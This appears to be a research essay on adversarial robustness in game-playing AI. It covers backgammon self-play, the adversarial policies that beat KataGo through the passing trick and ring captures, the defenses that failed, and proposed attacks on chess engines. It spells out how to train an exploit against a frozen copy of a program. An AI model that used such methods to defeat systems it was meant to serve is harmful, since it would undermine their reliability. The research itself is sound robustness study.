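Tesauro thought the dice were critical to TD-Gammon's success. They force a program to visit varied positions during self-play, whereas a program learning chess or Go might keep playing the same few kinds of game. They also smooth out the values a program has to learn. Moving one pawn can turn a won chess position into a draw, but moving one backgammon checker usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, so a network that is a little inaccurate tends to make small errors.

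In *Why Did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair (1996) tested how much of TD-Gammon's success depended on temporal-difference learning. They started with a network whose weights were all zero and had it play slightly altered copies of itself. When a copy won often enough, which early on meant three games out of four, they changed the network's weights. By 20,000 generations, the network's losses against Pubeval, a strong benchmark program, had fallen from 100% to about 67%. They attributed much of TD-Gammon's success to backgammon itself and to learning against an opponent that improves at the same pace.

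Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argue that backgammon keeps self-play from settling into poor equilibria, where two copies of a program fall into a kind of collusion, for example by repeating the same type of game and never learning about positions where both are vulnerable. Tesauro, in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that their network was much weaker than his 1992 networks and had probably learned only a simple, linear approximation of good play. Both can be right, since the dice may help a crude method avoid poor equilibria but still leave it playing weakly.

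Strehl found that adding deliberate exploration to PureTD's training helped little, which supports part of Tesauro's account. But the dice also add noise. Strehl compared learning from one random roll at a time with averaging over all 21 possible rolls. Both methods started from the same network, which was 0.028 points a game behind the finished one. Averaging closed the gap in 65 million games, while the best version that used single rolls was still 0.026 points behind after 358 million.

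The dice are also why a program can manage with little look-ahead. In PureTD's games without the cube, each position led to an average of 397 others after one turn, so looking three turns ahead would mean examining about 63 million positions without pruning. Long forced sequences are also rare. A trap that needs one particular roll of two different numbers on each of three turns works once in 5,832 attempts, whereas a chess player can prepare a combination of that length and know that it will work.

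This makes steering harder but still possible. A player can leave checkers exposed in the hope of reaching a back game, but the opponent need not hit them, and Chow notes that back games are uncommon even when a player tries for them. Suppose steering loses an attacker 0.05 points a game and succeeds one time in ten. The attacker then gains overall only if the program gives away more than half a point in each position the attacker reaches. The program can also double when the attacker falls behind, so the attacker must either pass and lose a point or play on for twice the stake.

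The variety that dice add to training is also limited. Dice lead a program to many positions similar to those it would choose, but seldom to ones that require both players to make a long series of unusual decisions. This would explain why PureTD plays ordinary positions so well but still has trouble in back games.

### Errors at unlimited stakes

Because of the doubling cube, a program with a rare weakness can lose a very large number of points in a single game. Roughly two of every million games in Strehl's matches reached a complicated back game that neither program could evaluate correctly, and both kept doubling. In ten million games against GNU Backgammon set to look one turn ahead, PureTD won one game at a stake of $2^{27}$ points, or about 134 million. That game alone would have raised PureTD's average win from 0.027 points a game to about 13, so Strehl capped each result at 128 points.

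Repeated doubling is not always a mistake. Zare (2004), in *Undefined Equity*, describes a position in which whoever rolls a six first gains a huge advantage. A player fails to roll one with probability 25/36. If the stake doubles on every turn until someone succeeds, the amount at risk on turn $n$, weighted by the chance of getting there, grows in proportion to

$$\left(2 \times \frac{25}{36}\right)^n \approx 1.39^n$$

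and the average result may have no definite value. Chow, in *Are there undefined equities in backgammon?*, concludes from an October 2026 analysis that some positions very likely have no equity, though the argument falls slightly short of a proof.

If this were true of the starting position, exploitability would be undefined in money games with an unlimited cube, because there would be no value of perfect play to compare with. Zare's *Backgammon Ends* shows that perfect play exists if the cube has a maximum or the players compete for a fixed number of points. Exploitability then has a definite value, but nobody has computed it for full-size backgammon the way Bowling and colleagues did for limit hold'em.

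An attacker could at least establish a lower bound on a program's exploitability. Timbers and colleagues point out that once one player's strategy is fixed, finding a best response becomes an ordinary single-player learning problem. PureTD's code and networks are public, so a researcher could freeze a copy, limit the doubling cube and train an adversarial policy against it, starting some practice games from back-game positions. If the adversary beat PureTD from the normal starting position but lost to other programs that PureTD beats, the results would form the same kind of cycle that revealed KataGo's weakness.

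Detecting such a weakness from ordinary results would take many games. With a standard deviation of 3 points a game, a player who gained an average of 0.1 points a game would need about 2,400 games before their expected lead exceeded 1.64 standard deviations of the total score, the threshold used for Cepheus. Strehl's later tests subtract an estimate of each player's luck with the dice, which can cut the number of games needed by a factor of ten or more.

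## Why were Go programs broken when no comparable exploit is known in chess?

Researchers broke KataGo by training a program solely to beat it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on a modern version of Stockfish or Leela, so chess engines have barely been tested with the method that worked in Go. Chess might be harder to exploit for several plausible reasons, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

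### Training against a frozen copy

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained could only place stones or pass during a game. In training, it could also run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but not the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access.

The adversary used the same kind of network and tree search as KataGo, with three main changes:

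- It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
- Its search modeled KataGo. Whenever the search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it drew a reply at random using the probabilities from KataGo's policy. This ignores KataGo's own search. A more accurate version ran that search in full each time, but multiplied the cost by KataGo's number of visits.
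- Its opponents got harder in steps. An untrained network almost always loses to a strong program, so the adversary started against an early version of KataGo without search. As it began to win, it moved on to later versions and then to versions with more search.

KataGo's type of network also predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, so the adversary could learn even from games it lost.

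### The passing trick

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and stones never move. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo was trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board, whereas people first remove stones that are certain to be captured. The first adversary took one corner and scattered stones across KataGo's much larger area. KataGo could have captured them but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, and the scattered stones kept KataGo from getting points for the empty space around them.

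This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training it took 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics card, or 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that the adversary would have lost these games under the scoring people normally use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

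### Capturing a ring

The researchers repeated the attack on this patched version, and the new adversary found something much harder to fix. It led KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring, with some of the adversary's stones inside. It then surrounded the ring from outside and filled its liberties, while KataGo did little to save it. These are the results with the adversary limited to 600 visits a move:

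| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule added? | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games played, the adversary's true win rate against KataGo at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo takes over an hour per move at that setting on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defense. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and searching more didn't help it. Training it took about 2,223 days of V100 GPU time, or 14% of the time used to train KataGo.

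For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often dropped sharply just one move before the adversary captured the ring.

### Other programs and human players

The same adversary, without further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. A member of the team points out in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that scoring 3.5% against the world's top human would suggest a rating in the top 250. The adversary's search modeled both programs as KataGo, so an adversary trained against them would probably do better.

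People can also use the attack effectively. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten FineArt, Sai and ELF OpenGo with rings.

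Less expert players also tried to exploit Go programs. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player got a KataGo bot to abandon a large group but still lost. Another beat a bot limited to 50 visits per move.

Tony Wang, a novice on the team, is one of the amateurs who have beaten the adversary itself. According to *Human games*, a page of the project's website, the adversary's search modeled Wang as KataGo with a single visit, so the adversary may have played worse than it could have. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

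### Three attempts at a defense

Wu began to patch KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days. After that, it won 47% of games against a patched network with 4,096 visits and 17.5% against one with 100,000.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defense on later networks, after Wu had raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. They also tried two defenses of their own. In one, KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds, and KataGo played 18% of its games in each round against the latest adversary. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the resulting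 program won two of three games against professionals.

New attacks beat all three:

| Defense | Attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
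| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back. But Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board, and the adversary arranges the game so that this rule blocks the recapture. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives.

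The nine rounds increased the computation needed to beat KataGo. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the defender's training computation and almost never won once the defender had 4,096 visits. The last adversary in the series used 26% and still won often when the defender had 65,536 visits. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had just trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Finding the next attack took 18 times as much computation as the defense.

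A poster in the forum thread had wondered whether KataGo could learn its weaknesses one by one until no obvious ones remained. These results are discouraging because most of the reliable new attacks still used rings. They differed mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and these differences matter little to a human defender.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since switched to transformers. According to its training site, the first official version to support them came out on July 29, 2026, and the volunteer-run training project began using them on August 25. The strongest network is now a transformer, although the developers suspect that training problems are still holding it back.

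The site's updates do not announce a fix for ring attacks, and there seems to be no published test of the new networks against a freshly trained adversary. The networks' ratings come only from games against other KataGo networks. The result for the vision transformer suggests that a transformer design alone would not remove the weakness, but KataGo's transformers are stronger than that one and may have trained on many more ring positions.

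### What researchers have tried in chess

The closest chess equivalent of the KataGo attack is an experiment by Timbers and colleagues, who used almost the same method on their copies of AlphaZero in both chess and Go. Like the KataGo attacker, theirs searched using the target's policy instead of its own on the target's turns.

In Go, the attacker learned to win however much the target searched, though learning took longer against more search. Wang and colleagues report that a later version of the paper gives win rates of 90% against the target without search and 65% against it with 800 visits. The first version attributes the wins to the scoring at the end of the game. The target's policy rated passing as very unlikely, so its search considered a pass only late in the game, and its value output then wrongly predicted a certain win. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23,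 but the pass already had so many visits that the target chose it anyway. This seems related to the passing trick, and a rule like the one Wang's team added to KataGo might have prevented it.

In chess, the attack failed against all but an early version of the target. Three separate runs gave similar results. The chess program resisted the attack better than the Go program even though it was the weaker of the two. Its policy alone could not beat Stockfish's lowest level, while the Go policy alone won every game against two established programs.

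But the attack on the chess program was small. Timbers and colleagues report using 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day, while Wang's team used 2,223 GPU days for the ring attack. That is about 33 times as many chip-days, though the chips differ. The chess attacker also started from a random network and never found a first win. Wang's adversary avoided that problem by starting against weak opponents. Timbers and colleagues could have tried something similar, since their attacker did beat an early version of the chess program and could have continued training against slightly later ones. This might not have worked, because Wang and colleagues found that an attack learned against an early KataGo did poorly against much later ones.

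Other researchers look for mistakes by changing a position. Lan and colleagues did this for Go and for NoGo, a variant in which captures are illegal, but not for chess. They added one black and one white stone where neither mattered, and used a program with 800 simulations a move to check that the chances of winning stayed about the same. In 58% of games from a collection of AlphaGo Zero's self-play, they found two stones that made KataGo play a losing move when it searched with 50 simulations. Without search, the attack succeeded in over 90% of cases. Amateur players reviewed some of the examples and agreed in 90% of them that KataGo's move was obviously worse.

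Wang and colleagues doubt that this describes a real threat. KataGo's network also sees the recent moves, so the added stones make it look as if KataGo has just played a pointless move. An opponent who could choose KataGo's moves could make it resign instead.

An extra piece usually matters in chess, so this test doesn't carry over directly. The closest thing to an attack on Leela itself is Fluri and colleagues' search for inconsistent scores, which didn't require winning a game. That search and decades of human attempts are some evidence that chess engines resist attack, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence that KataGo is vulnerable.

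### Connections across the board

Whether a Go group survives can depend on stones at the far end of it. Wu suggests, in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, that KataGo learned a way to count liberties that fails on rings. A convolutional network passes information only between neighboring points, one layer at a time. To count a group's liberties, each stone could add its own to the total reported from one side and pass the sum on to the other. In simplified form,

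$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

where $m_{i\to j}$ is the number that stone $i$ passes to its neighbor $j$, $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties stone $i$ adds, and $k$ runs over its other neighbors in the group.

In a line of 20 stones that add one liberty each, the messages stop growing when they reach the ends, and the total at every stone is correctly 20. If the same 20 stones form a ring, there are no ends, so each message keeps growing by one at every layer. After 20 layers, the total at each stone is 41, made up of its own liberty and 20 from each side. A group with 41 liberties would be in no danger, which would explain why KataGo doesn't defend it.

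Wu found that the misjudgment disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. Large rings that are not already safe for other reasons probably arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training did little to push KataGo toward a better method. Ju, Wu and colleagues provide further support in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They mixed transformer layers into a small convolutional network and tested it on 24 of the adversary's games. The attack's estimated success rate fell from 70% to 24%, but nobody retrained the adversary against the new network.

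When Tseng and colleagues retrained an adversary against a transformer, it won 78% of games. A transformer can connect any two points in a single layer, so slow message-passing can't be the whole explanation. Their transformer even misjudged rings on an 11-by-11 board, where distances are short. The rarity of rings in training may matter more than their size, but chess also has rare patterns, including fortresses. The type of network can't explain why nobody has broken Leela either. In *Lc0 Blog Post*, smatovic dates Leela's move to transformers to 2022, and no exploit of this kind is known against its earlier convolutional networks.

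Researchers could test Wu's idea by giving KataGo each group's exact number of liberties as an extra input, retraining it, and attacking it again with the same budget. If the new adversaries failed, long-range connections would be the likely cause of the weakness. If they found more attacks like the gift attack, Go programs would seem to have a broader problem.

### How far away the refutation is

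A ring with ten liberties takes ten moves to capture, or 19 half-moves including KataGo's replies, and there are often more than 200 legal moves at each turn. KataGo's search may not reach the capture in time to prevent it. Chess has far fewer moves to consider, and many blunders lose something within a few half-moves.

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often stayed high until the capture was one move away, though its search could easily have looked that far ahead. It must have given those moves too few visits or misjudged the positions along the way, and neither error comes from searching too few moves ahead. Chess also has deep refutations, such as the 30 half-moves of Plaskett's puzzle.

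The relevant depth is the number of half-moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the ring's capture. A researcher could measure this by going back through the lost games with a network that evaluates rings correctly and finding the last position with a saving move. If KataGo regularly missed rescues when the capture was only five half-moves away, while Leela found equally deep defenses with the same number of visits, depth would not explain the difference between the games.

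### Whether search gets a warning

A short search solved most of the "forgotten" chess puzzles because Leela's estimate jumped once the right move was played. KataGo's network still rated its ring of stones as safe several moves later, so the search did not steer it toward a defense.

The effect of extra search fits this account. Fluri and colleagues found that letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut the number of large inconsistencies in its scores by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The decline was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Increasing KataGo's search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits, reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97% to 72%. At the slowest of Leela's rates, that much extra search would have cut errors by a factor of about 60 and brought the win rate below 2%.

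The comparison is biased in favor of chess because Fluri's figures describe errors in a sample of positions, while Wang's adversary used months of computing time to find the errors that search does not fix. Chess engines make such errors too, including Stockfish's misjudgment of its trapped rook. An attacker would need only one such pattern that it could reach reliably.

Researchers could test directly whether search protects chess engines by training an adversary against Leela Chess Zero, raising Leela's search in steps from one visit per move to a million, and recording the adversary's win rate at each step. If the adversary stopped winning once Leela used a few hundred visits, chess engines would owe much of their robustness to search. If its win rate fell as slowly as it did in the attacks on KataGo, chess engines would have no special protection compared with Go programs.

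### Room for a draw

A chess player who makes one mistake can often still draw, whereas Go games usually can't end in a draw because White receives extra points that include a half point. An exploit in chess therefore has to cause a larger error, or several errors. Draws also make it harder to train an attack. The attacker in the Timbers experiment drew about a tenth of its chess games even against an opponent that moved at random.

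A margin for error protects a program only from small mistakes, though, and KataGo's mistakes were huge. Losing the ring of stones was enough to lose it the game, even when it had started with nine extra stones. A chess engine that misjudged a position that badly would lose too.

Researchers could answer much of this question from the adversary's existing games, without new training. They could count every game decided by fewer than 20 points as a draw and see whether the adversary's win rate changes much. To measure the effect on training, they could attack the same chess engine twice, once under normal scoring and once with every draw counted as a win for the attacker.

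How long a losing player can survive may matter more. By KataGo's estimate, the adversary was hopelessly behind for most of the game, yet it had time to complete the ring. A chess player that far behind usually gets checkmated. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but researchers could end each Go game as soon as one side leads by 50 points, as estimated by a network that evaluates rings correctly.

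### Variety and years of testing

Most public Go programs follow the AlphaZero method and share its mistakes. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings of stones, and all three badly misjudged them. The leading chess engines are more varied, since Stockfish and Leela use different searches and very different networks. People have also looked for weaknesses in chess programs for decades, and correspondence players and Fishtest add an enormous number of games.

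Variety among engines does little to protect any one of them, because an adversary needs to beat only one fixed copy. Long use is also weak evidence of safety. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones before their adversary did.

Researchers could check whether testing has made chess engines more robust by attacking an old version of Stockfish and a current one with the same amount of compute, after limiting the current version's search until the two were equally strong. If years of testing had removed exploits, the old version should be easier to exploit. They could then try the successful attacks on Leela. Any that worked would suggest that Leela and Stockfish share more blind spots than their designs imply.

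### How many replies the search checks

In one of Lan's examples, KataGo had not found the right move after 50 simulations because its policy gave that move too low a probability. The pass that lost the AlphaZero copy its Go games was a similar case, because the search reached it too late to correct its value. Alpha-beta search doesn't depend on a policy in this way. Stockfish examines unpromising moves less deeply, but it looks at far more of them, so it is less likely to overlook a strong reply only a few half-moves away.

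Alpha-beta programs check more replies, but that can't explain why nobody has broken Leela, which chooses moves to examine in much the same way as KataGo. Checking more replies also helps only if the evaluation improves after the right reply, or if the search reaches the capture itself. An alpha-beta Go program that scored a ring of stones as safe at the end of every line would have no reason to defend it.

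Researchers could separate the effects of the search and the network by swapping them. They would run Leela's network and Stockfish's network under both alpha-beta search and MCTS, adjust the thinking time until all four programs were about equally strong, and attack each with the same budget. If both alpha-beta versions resisted and both MCTS versions lost, the search method would be the likely cause. If Leela with its normal MCTS search resisted an attack as large as the one on KataGo, MCTS alone could not be the reason KataGo lost.
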